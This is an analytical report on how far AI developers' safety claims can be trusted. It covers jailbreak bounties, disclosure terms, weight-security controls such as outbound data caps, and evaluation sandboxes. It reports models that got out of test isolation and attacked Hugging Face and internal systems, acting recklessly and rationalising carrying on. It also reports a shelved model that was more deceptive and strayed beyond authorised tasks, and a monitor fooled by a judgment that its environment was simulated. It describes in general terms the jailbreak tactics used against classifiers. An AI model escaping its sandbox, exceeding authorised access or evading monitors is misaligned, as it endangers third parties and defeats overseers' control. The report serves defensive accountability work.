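Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic chose that goal because making a weapon takes many steps. In its account of the safeguards it later required for its more capable models, Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

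Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with their most successful participant, whom they credit with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If partial answers were worthless, that person would complete ten steps only 0.6% of the time. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker could reword a failed question or switch to another jailbreak. Willison's objection therefore has some force, though Sharma and colleagues did publish the partial successes. They also found that many of these were weaker than their scores suggested, because participants had raised the scores with long, rambling answers.

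### What Anthropic changed

Some attackers in the public round replaced the name of a chemical weapon with a harmless word such as "water". A filter that sees only the answer can't easily recognise this trick. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier that replaced this filter, an "exchange" classifier that reads the question and answer together. To save money, Anthropic then put a cheap filter in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. The production version, whose cheap filter is a probe like Fable 5's, refused 0.05% of real traffic.

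Anthropic also made the bounty more attractive by raising the top reward to $35,000, shifting money from partial successes to universal ones, and giving participants practice questions with the grading criteria. It published results for four systems, including the old design.

| System | Attempts | Answered at least six of eight questions | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
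| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Finding no universal jailbreaks in the production version is weaker evidence of an improvement than it looks. At the old design's rate of four in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, with about a 32% chance of none. This result alone therefore favours the new design over the old by a ratio of at most three to one. Even that figure is rough, because the calculation treats the attempts as independent and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds.

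The zero result for the two-stage version is stronger evidence, because the same calculation gives only a 4% chance of finding nothing in 569,000 attempts. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty was reasonable evidence that the defence had improved, but it did not show that the best attackers would fail.

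A result of zero universal jailbreaks also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, but the headline result counts only attacks that worked on all eight questions. After 30 hours of work, someone broke the production version on at least six of the eight, which would have counted as universal under FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

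### Current bounties and their terms

OpenAI began its biology bounties in July 2025 with the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). Vetted applicants had to find a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and the first team to get the answers using several prompts would receive $10,000. The terms of the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) were almost the same, but the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation.

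OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five, dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts, and limited the contest to Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. If nobody had won, that would have been little evidence about ChatGPT. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

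OpenAI's announcements of these programmes don't report how earlier rounds ended. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won, because somebody had won too easily, or because too few skilled people had applied.

Anthropic's closed bounty programme, which covers biological and related weapons, tests classifiers before their public release, so the company has time to fix what participants find. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000, and Anthropic says it limits entry so it can respond quickly to each submission. That round ended in May 2025, and a successor for Claude Opus 4 began four days later. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people find on social media or forums.

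After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026, with very different terms.

| Programme | Who may enter | What qualifies | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Vetted applicants | One prompt that defeats a set list of questions | $50,000 | Secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic, biological and related weapons | Invited applicants | A universal jailbreak, with less for partial success | $35,000 in the latest published rounds | Only with Anthropic's consent |
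| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | A potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |

A researcher can therefore be paid for a jailbreak or be free to discuss it, but none of the three programmes offers both. The developer also does the grading in all three.

The companies' larger public bounties do not fill the gap. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from the safety bounty it opened to everyone in March. The bounty covers prompt injection, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works on one victim in three would not qualify, even though it could do a great deal of damage in a mass email.

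### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they ran. Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the reporting tools built into its products. This reasoning has some merit, because a bounty works best when a developer can fix each flaw and close the report, but AISI kept finding similar jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones.

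But this is a better argument against paying for every jailbreak than against accepting reports of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but can't explain the method behind it and gets no acknowledgement. A second form, for illegal content, warns that Google may take no action.

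SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned of this in 2024, and note that OpenAI at first supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. This shows that companies worry about liability, but not that SpaceXAI ignored the email for that reason. An unanswered report is also a record, and arguably harder to explain in court than an answered one. It seems at least as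 likely that too few people were assigned to read the inbox.

### The dispute over secrecy

Participants in the paid bounties sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that these restrictions have no end date. In ordinary software security, researchers customarily kept quiet about a flaw for a few months while the company fixed it, and then published.

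The agreements also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Participants don't know exactly how the company will judge their work either, because it hasn't published its criteria. A developer that wants to advertise a clean result has a reason to grade submissions strictly. Gleave reports that companies dispute how serious FAR.AI's findings are and promise no particular fix, even though FAR.AI has contacts inside them.

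Developers have a good case for some secrecy. A working universal jailbreak for biology could help someone build a weapon, and both critics agree that nobody should post one before the developer has fixed it. The case may be even stronger than for ordinary software, where a patch usually protects everyone who installs it, because a blocked jailbreak can still help attackers find a variant. Detailed grading criteria could also reveal which information matters most to someone building a weapon.

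None of this requires a developer to hide how many jailbreaks people found or how long the fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make now:

1. Limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
2. Publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
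3. Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, instead of for a month or two on one product.
4. Share jailbreaks and fixes with other developers regularly, and publish how often this happens.

Companies have already made a start. OpenAI's biology programme now runs all year, Anthropic's cyber programme has no NDA, and Anthropic has drafted a severity scale to try to set public criteria. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information. Extending the cyber programme's terms to biology would be harder, because even a general description of a biological jailbreak might help an attacker more. But telling governments and other developers about one is much less risky than telling the public, so a confidentiality exception for them seems the easiest to justify.

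Both critics have a stake in the outcome. Barton-Cooper is describing his own ignored report, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments. But their account of the terms is easy to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of those terms.

### Safe harbour and an independent route

Looking for a jailbreak usually means breaking the developer's usage rules, since the tester has to ask for forbidden content. Security researchers with the same problem rely on safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its testing policy.

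Anthropic includes such a promise in the May 2026 terms of its public security bounty, for research that it judges to be in good faith and in line with the policy. Jailbreaks are out of scope under the same terms, but Anthropic asks people who find one to email enough detail to reproduce it. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic also excludes adversarial testing of its models but welcomes reports of jailbreaks. A cautious lawyer could conclude that Anthropic wants these reports but hasn't promised to protect the work needed to produce them.

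Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't cite any case of a developer suing someone for reporting a jailbreak, so the legal danger may be small. The risk of being sued or losing an account could still deter an independent researcher who can't afford a lawyer or who needs the account for other work. Developers could easily fix this by stating that safe harbour covers good-faith jailbreak testing and protects the tester's account.

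In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Since 1988, the centre has taken reports of software vulnerabilities, contacted every affected company, arranged for the flaws to stay secret while the companies prepared fixes, and then published an advisory. A researcher who found a jailbreak that works on several developers' models would need to submit only one report, and no single company could suppress it.

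FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and developers don't have to cooperate with it. CERT/CC also can't grant safe harbour on developers' behalf. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent body to grade jailbreaks as well, pay rewards from a fund that developers finance, and publish how long each company takes to fix the jailbreaks. A centre that held many unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves, so it would need very good security.

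### What a failure to find a jailbreak shows

A null result is informative only if someone would probably have claimed the prize if the defence were weak. Suppose a skilled attacker could break a weak defence in a few weeks but would need many months to break a strong one. The two invented programmes below both end with the announcement "no universal jailbreak found".

| | Programme A | Programme B |
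|---|---|---|
| People invited | 400 | 12 |
| People who make a serious attempt | 40 | 12 |
| Pay | $25,000 to the first winner | A daily fee, plus a prize for each jailbreak |
| Success rule | One prompt must answer all ten questions | One method must answer eight of ten |
| Each serious tester's chance of success if the defence is weak | 1% | 25% |
| Chance that nobody succeeds if it is weak | 67% | 3% |
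| Chance that nobody succeeds if it is strong | 99% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 1.5 | about 28 |

A reader who was 50% confident that the defence was strong should be about 60% confident after Programme A and 97% confident after Programme B. Programme A would look more impressive in a system card because it had far more participants. These percentages hold only if testers succeed or fail independently. In practice, testers read the same forums and try many of the same tricks, so both results are somewhat weaker evidence.

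Total hours can mislead in the same way as headcounts. The 4,720 hours spent on Anthropic's closed bounty averaged about 26 per active participant. In the later rounds, the people who found universal jailbreaks of the old design reported an average of 27 hours, and the one person who beat the exchange classifier needed 100. Many participants in the first bounty probably stopped before success became likely.

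How long people keep trying depends partly on what else they could do with their time. Anthropic's closed bounty paid an average of about $20 an hour. Someone who thought three weeks of full-time work would give them a 5% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 could expect to earn about the same hourly rate. OpenAI offers much more for other flaws, now up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding in its bug bounty (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a total of $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. Many people will share that money, but it shows that developers have to compete for good testers.

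Secrecy lowers the reward further, because a winner who can't describe the work gains little reputation from it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one person on the forum Hacker News who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Each capable tester who stays away makes it more likely that a weak defence will go unnoticed. Anthropic has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it to criminals if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it.

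A developer could make a null result much more useful without revealing any prompts. Readers need to know how many testers were active, how many attempts they made, how many hours they spent, what counted as a success, and which successes the developer disallowed. They also need the partial successes, because a defence that nobody beat on more than one question out of ten has held up much better than one that several people beat on nine. Anthropic has published most of this for its constitutional classifiers, and OpenAI could do the same for its biology bounties.

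The time from report to fix would show how long the public is exposed after someone finds a jailbreak. Even for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three working days but sets no deadline for a fix. The developer should also report what happened when the original finder tried again, as AISI did with GPT-5.6.

The most useful retest of the constitutional classifiers would involve the experts who broke the two-stage version outside the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but their results for the production version come from the bounty. Readers would learn more from how long the same experts took to break the production version, or how long they tried before giving up, than from another bounty round in which nobody claimed the prize.

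## Claims about protecting model weights and test environments

A developer can fix a jailbreak found through a bug bounty, but it cannot update a stolen copy of a model's weights. The thief can keep running that copy without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans. Anthropic fears that theft would give attackers "persistent and unfettered access", which matters most to someone who needs many exchanges with a model to build a weapon.

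Claims about defences against weight theft are among the hardest in a system card for outsiders to check. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, but breaking into a developer's servers without permission is a crime, so readers depend on what the company chooses to write.

### Two lists of controls

OpenAI covers the subject in one paragraph on page 79 of its GPT-5.6 card, under the heading "Security Controls". The paragraph describes a "defense-in-depth approach" (several layers of protection) that relies on "access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring". Egress controls restrict what data can leave a network. OpenAI also says it has built detections specifically for weight theft and has internal teams for incident response, threat intelligence and insider risk.

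OpenAI doesn't say in this paragraph which attackers the measures should stop, whether anyone has tested them, or whether an auditor has seen them. It is far more candid two pages earlier, where it reports successful jailbreaks by AISI, an outside tester. A company with easily stolen weights would also have access controls and monitoring and could have written the same paragraph, so the paragraph is almost no evidence either way about how good OpenAI's security is.

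Anthropic gives more detail in its February 2026 risk report, which lists ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, staff devices run only pre-approved software, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic also says its ASL-3 protections, the stronger of its two tiers, should stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not state hackers with new methods of attack.

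*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the next edition, reports that Anthropic kept these limits and added that no frontier developer can yet stop such state hackers. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. In February it had marked a redaction on only one, the two-person rule. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic found more exceptions or disclosed them more thoroughly. Either way, a company that only wanted to look secure would be unlikely to reveal that most of its listed controls have caveats.

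### Naming the attacker

Anthropic's security standard cites *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
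| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies in their top-priority operations |

A developer can test the claim that its security stops most criminals but not the top state agencies. It can hire people with a criminal gang's skills, give them a gang's budget and several months, and see whether they reach the weights. No such test could disprove a claim of "defence in depth", because the term means only that there is more than one layer of protection, which would still be true if the testers got through every layer.

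Anthropic's claim can be tested this way, and the company says professional penetration testers simulate attacks on its systems. But its ASL-3 report doesn't say how far the testers got.

It also matters which attackers a claim excludes. Anthropic's ASL-3 claim excludes "sophisticated insiders". It defines these as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, not just trained spies as the term might suggest. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights, so ASL-3 seems to fall short of RAND's third level, at least for insiders.

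The change log of Anthropic's safety policy shows that this exclusion used to be narrower. Until May 2025, when Anthropic first applied ASL-3, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision", which understates it. But outsiders could see the change and object because Anthropic publishes its list of attackers, whereas OpenAI could relax its requirements in the same way without changing its paragraph.

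*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found commitments to protect model weights in 11 of 12 developers' policies, including Google DeepMind's. The version of Google's framework that METR reviewed recommends security levels based on RAND's scale, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. This is more precise than OpenAI's paragraph, but a recommended level is a target, so to judge a particular Gemini model, a reader would need to know which level its servers had reached and who had checked.

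### How a limit on outbound data works

Anthropic caps outbound traffic and explains this control well enough for outsiders to see why it should help. A frontier model's weights take up several terabytes, while the text it sends to customers is small, so the cap slows down a thief much more than it slows down the service.

time needed to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

The table uses invented numbers. The file is 2 terabytes, and the monitoring has a 20% chance of detecting the theft each day it continues.

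| Outbound limit (invented) | Time to copy the weights | Chance of noticing before the copy is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 40 gigabits per second, no real cap | 7 minutes | 0.1% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 4% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 34% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 98% |

The monitoring is equally mediocre in every row, but with the tightest cap there are more than two weeks to detect the theft. A real network is harder to protect because the cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need, and it has to apply to the combined traffic through every exit. A thief could also compress the copy to a quarter of the size, which would cut the 18.5 days to less than five and the chance of noticing to 64%.

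In May 2025 Anthropic called its bandwidth limits "preliminary" and expected them to become tight enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. The February 2026 list includes bandwidth limits but gives no rate or measure of progress. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default as part of a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026. Presumably at least some clusters did not block all outbound traffic by default during most of the first year of ASL-3.

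Anthropic could show that its cap on the rate of outbound data works without revealing the rate. A red team could try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights out of the company's systems, and Anthropic could publish how much of it got out before someone stopped the transfer.

### Test environments that were not sealed

To measure how well a model can hack, testers turn off its cyber safeguards and have it attack practice targets, usually on a closed network. Outsiders rarely learn whether claims about this isolation are true, but they did in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported that models under test had reached real systems on the internet.

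| Test | Internet access intended? | What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own environment | No | Models got past the controls meant to isolate them | Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion; OpenAI also detected it |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular, a testing company | No | A configuration error left internet access open | Anthropic searched its old records |
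| OpenAI's models at Irregular | No | A configuration error left internet access open | Irregular told OpenAI |
| Both companies' models at AISI | Yes | The instructions didn't state how the models could use the internet | AISI noticed unusual data transfers |

The first incident is the most relevant to OpenAI's "Security Controls" paragraph. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to 11 July. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that its models also attacked OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already contained the attack when OpenAI contacted it.

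The card listed egress controls and monitoring, but in this test environment such measures did not stop the attack in time, and nothing in the card's paragraph would have helped a reader predict that. OpenAI's weights may have stronger protection, so the attack doesn't show that anyone could have stolen them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt in every affected test told Claude it had no internet access, and that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It also says the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The incidents therefore reveal little about how well Anthropic protects its model weights, but they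 are strong evidence that a developer can sincerely describe an environment as isolated when nobody has checked.

Anthropic's first account was also wrong about how many incidents there were and how the models had behaved. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, only because it was collecting records for an outside review by METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It deserves credit for publishing both corrections.

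AISI's experience gives a rough idea of how long monitoring can take to catch a problem. It began its tests on 25 July, noticed the unusual transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). In the invented example above, a thief with three days could copy about a sixth of the weights under the 10-megabit cap, but all of them under the 100-megabit cap.

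Anthropic has since published some results for its monitors. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying incident, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic was testing against incidents it already knew about, so these results have the usual weakness of static tests. They are still more informative than a system card that only lists "monitoring" as a safeguard.

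Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. OpenAI promised to review how it and its testers agree on isolation, monitoring and stop conditions. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

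### Checking the defences without publishing them

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Anthropic says it weighs openness against "the imperative to protect sensitive security details". A list of exceptions to the two-person rule would help thieves, as would the exact threshold for an alarm, because they could stay below it. These reasons don't apply to the name of an auditor, the kind of attacker the auditor considered or the date of the audit. A developer could also publish whether the defences held, once it had fixed any weaknesses.

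Financial auditors keep most of their findings private but publish an opinion, and auditors of AI security could do the same. Anthropic has certificates under general security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and says that outside audits of its early ASL-3 plans led to "important suggestions". But the certificates don't establish that Anthropic could keep a criminal gang from reaching the weights, and it hasn't published the suggestions. A useful opinion would state which systems the auditor examined, which attackers the audit considered, and whether the controls worked throughout the audit period.

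A company can list a control that is switched off. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, about 50,000 contractors used the company's models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse. An auditor sampling that traffic might have found the gap much sooner. The auditors that leading developers have agreed to hire under a White House accord could do such sampling if their brief includes it.

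Outside testers often have too little time before a launch. The head of one testing company told Axios (*AI's alarming new skill*) that the testing period had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days. Short deadlines affect audits of weight security less, because auditors can examine the servers between launches and one audit may cover several models.

Developers could also publish summaries of penetration tests. Anthropic has done something similar for the system that monitors its own use of AI agents. A METR employee attacked that system for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic disclosed that it had fixed some of them, but did not describe any of the vulnerabilities in the public report. It also disclosed how much traffic the monitors check, from all of it in one category to 0.2% or less in others. Readers can learn from such a summary that someone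 competent tested the system, that it had flaws and that some may still be open, without attackers learning much.

Internal reviews are a poor substitute for outside ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions and excessive redactions in the August report. The review took 24 minutes and began with a statement of Claude's conflict of interest. A review like this can catch honest mistakes quickly, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and what it could see. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers.

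Governments are probably the only inspectors who could test a claim of security at RAND's top two levels, because their agencies know how state hackers work and can keep the results classified. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested that frontier developers should answer to a government agency with the power to act on what it finds. After the summer's incidents, US politicians had to rely on letters, such as one in which the Office of Rep. Casar sent Anthropic a list of questions the company had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents were the only ones.

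Inspection also has risks. An agency that knew every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. If it kept its verdicts secret, the public would have to trust the agency as well as the company. It could reduce the second problem by publishing the security level each developer had passed and the inspection date, while keeping everything else classified.

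## Which criteria separated real mitigations from empty ones

A reader who has only the system card needs criteria for deciding whether a safeguard works, and seven come up repeatedly in the cases. For each one, the table gives a case where it leads to the right verdict, a case where it misleads, and a way a developer could satisfy it without making the system harder to attack.

| Criterion | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | How to satisfy it without better security |
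|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial replication | The twelve published defences, most of which fell to adaptive attackers | GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks although AISI had kept breaking its safeguards | Invite weak attackers |
| Attack success rate, with attacker, attempts and safeguards stated | Claude Opus 5, where the stated conditions explain most of the spread from 0% to 91% | OpenAI's 0% for one patched jailbreak of GPT-5.6 | Use attacks that the model already resists |
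| Independent access | AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 | CAISI's tests of Fable 5, known only from a sentence of praise in Anthropic's post | Allow a few days, then summarise the findings in-house |
| Disclosed regressions | GPT-6.2, whose weaker jailbreak resistance OpenAI reported | Fable 5, whose card included worse browser results but highlighted a record score | Put the bad result where few people will look |
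| Retest after each fix | GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released with an unverified fix | The 99% block rate for "fix this code" | Rerun only the reported attack |
| Freedom to publish | GPT-5.5, because AISI published its own finding | Anthropic's classifier bounties, which bound testers to secrecy but produced detailed results | Let outsiders publish only about products already on sale |
| Consequences for release | GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI delayed to strengthen its safeguards | Fable 5, withdrawn over a jailbreak with no demonstrated gain over weaker models | Announce a delay that would have happened anyway |

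OpenAI's paragraph on protecting GPT-5.6's weights meets none of the seven criteria, but the weights may still be well protected.

### How good was the attacker?

A successful attack proves that a defence can fail. After a failed attack, readers need to know who was attacking. If a tester would break a weak defence with probability *q*, the tester's failure can multiply the odds that the defence is strong by at most

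1 ÷ (1 − *q*)

When a tester who breaks half of all weak defences fails to break a particular one, the odds that it is strong at most double. If the tester breaks nine in ten weak defences, the odds can rise up to tenfold. Trying the same attacks on an undefended model, as Nasr and colleagues did, takes little extra work and gives a rough idea of *q*, the share of weak defences the tester breaks.

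Very good attackers can break strong and weak defences alike, so replication only separates real mitigations from empty ones if the tester reports the effort as well as the outcome. By late 2025 AISI had broken every system it had tested, so only the time each attack took could show which safeguards were stronger. A count of broken defences would also rate PIGuard the same as Spotlighting, although PIGuard slowed attackers far more.

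A crude test, such as FAR.AI's fixed list of old techniques, can find the weakest products but can't rank the ones it fails to break. A developer whose model resists attacks fairly well will be tempted to report only this kind of test, so readers should also look for how many hours an expert spent trying to break the model.

A replicated result also applies only to the version the tester attacked, and developers keep changing safeguards after launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer hold.

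### Success rates depend on the choice of attacks

Suppose half of 40 new attacks succeed against a model and all 60 old ones fail. Its developer reports an attack success rate of 20%. If the developer adds 300 more old attacks that also fail, the rate drops to 5% although the model hasn't changed. The developer could correctly describe the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in both cases.

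The choice of test can reverse a ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reports that Grok 4.3 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on HarmBench, scoring 0.91 to Gemini's 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Gemini did better on Agent Red Teaming, scoring 68.0 to Grok's 90.1, where lower is better. Agent Red Teaming covers agents and prompt injection, so both results may well be right. But xAI and Google could each make their own model look safer by publishing only the comparison it won, without saying anything false.

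Buyers who compare published rates can also punish the developer that discloses most. Anthropic published the 91% for Opus 5, while Google reported only "increased resistance" in its Gemini 3 card. A buyer who ranked developers by their worst published number would put Anthropic last and have no number to count against Google. If enough buyers did this, developers would stop publishing their harder tests. Buyers can avoid this mistake by treating a missing rate as missing evidence and by comparing developers only on the same attacks, as Gray Swan's benchmark allows.

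A rate that a developer measured on an attack it had just patched, like OpenAI's 0% for GPT-5.6, is of little use even if the developer fully discloses the test conditions. Developers could routinely produce more useful figures by keeping some attackers away from the staff who tune the safeguards, much as OpenAI kept one attacker model out of training for GPT-6 Astra.

### Five weeks or five days

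Chris Canal, chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that testing windows had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days. This is one person's account, and the article gives no figures for individual developers. OpenAI and Google both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. SecureBio had early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. These figures are compatible with Canal's claim, but they don't show how long testers used to get.

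A clean result from a short test is much weaker evidence than one from a long test. Suppose an expert needs ten working days on average to break a weak defence, with the same chance of success each day, and could never break a strong one. In five weeks the expert would miss the weakness about 8% of the time, so finding nothing would make the odds that the defence is strong about 12 times higher. In five days the expert would miss it 61% of the time, and finding nothing would make those odds only about 1.6 times higher. If a card mentions "external testing" without dates, readers can't tell whether the test was short or long.

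Payment is a less serious problem than it appears. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Google says much the same. This rules out paying for a favourable result, but a tester who hopes for more work still has a reason to be agreeable. OpenAI says AISI, CAISI and METR have no financial ties to it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund instead, so that no tester depends on a single client. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but the forum is the companies' own industry body, so someone else would have to choose the testers.

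Restrictions on what testers can publish matter more. OpenAI lets outsiders publish freely about a model after its release, but those who test it before release are bound by a non-disclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in the system card. Google writes its own summaries of what testers found. SecureBio has still released its own report on GPT-5.5 and plans to do so for other models when transparency requires it. Such a report deserves more trust than the developer's paragraph about the same test.

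Outside testers also rarely check the developer's own numbers. In evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of independent experts verifying internal evaluations for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Such checks can matter a good deal. For example, Gray Swan found that Anthropic had mislabelled some runs as "without thinking".

### What developers do with bad results

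A disclosed regression is good evidence of candour, since a developer has little reason to invent one. But it is easy to disclose one badly, as Anthropic did with browser attacks in its Fable 5 card. Cards would serve readers better if each repeated every security test from the previous one, with the old and new scores side by side. A developer could then no longer drop a test after a poor result, or leave out the predecessor's score as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 on its harder injection test.

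A retest should count only if it includes new attacks, preferably by whoever found the flaw. This criterion would exclude both the 99% result for "fix this code" and OpenAI's 0% result.

Freedom to publish is a weaker criterion than it sounds, because testers may find nothing worth publishing. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks lets people publish but may attract few skilled testers, while its paid bounties produced detailed results despite their secrecy agreements. Freedom to publish matters most when the developer's account is misleading, as with GPT-5.5, where readers could compare OpenAI's wording with AISI's.

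As for consequences, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve developers' safety policies. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

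A test result has nevertheless stopped a release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

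These tests concerned the model's own conduct, not security, so the decision is weak evidence that a jailbreak would stop a launch. OpenAI released both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 despite unsettled questions about jailbreaks. The closest security equivalent to the decision is OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra.

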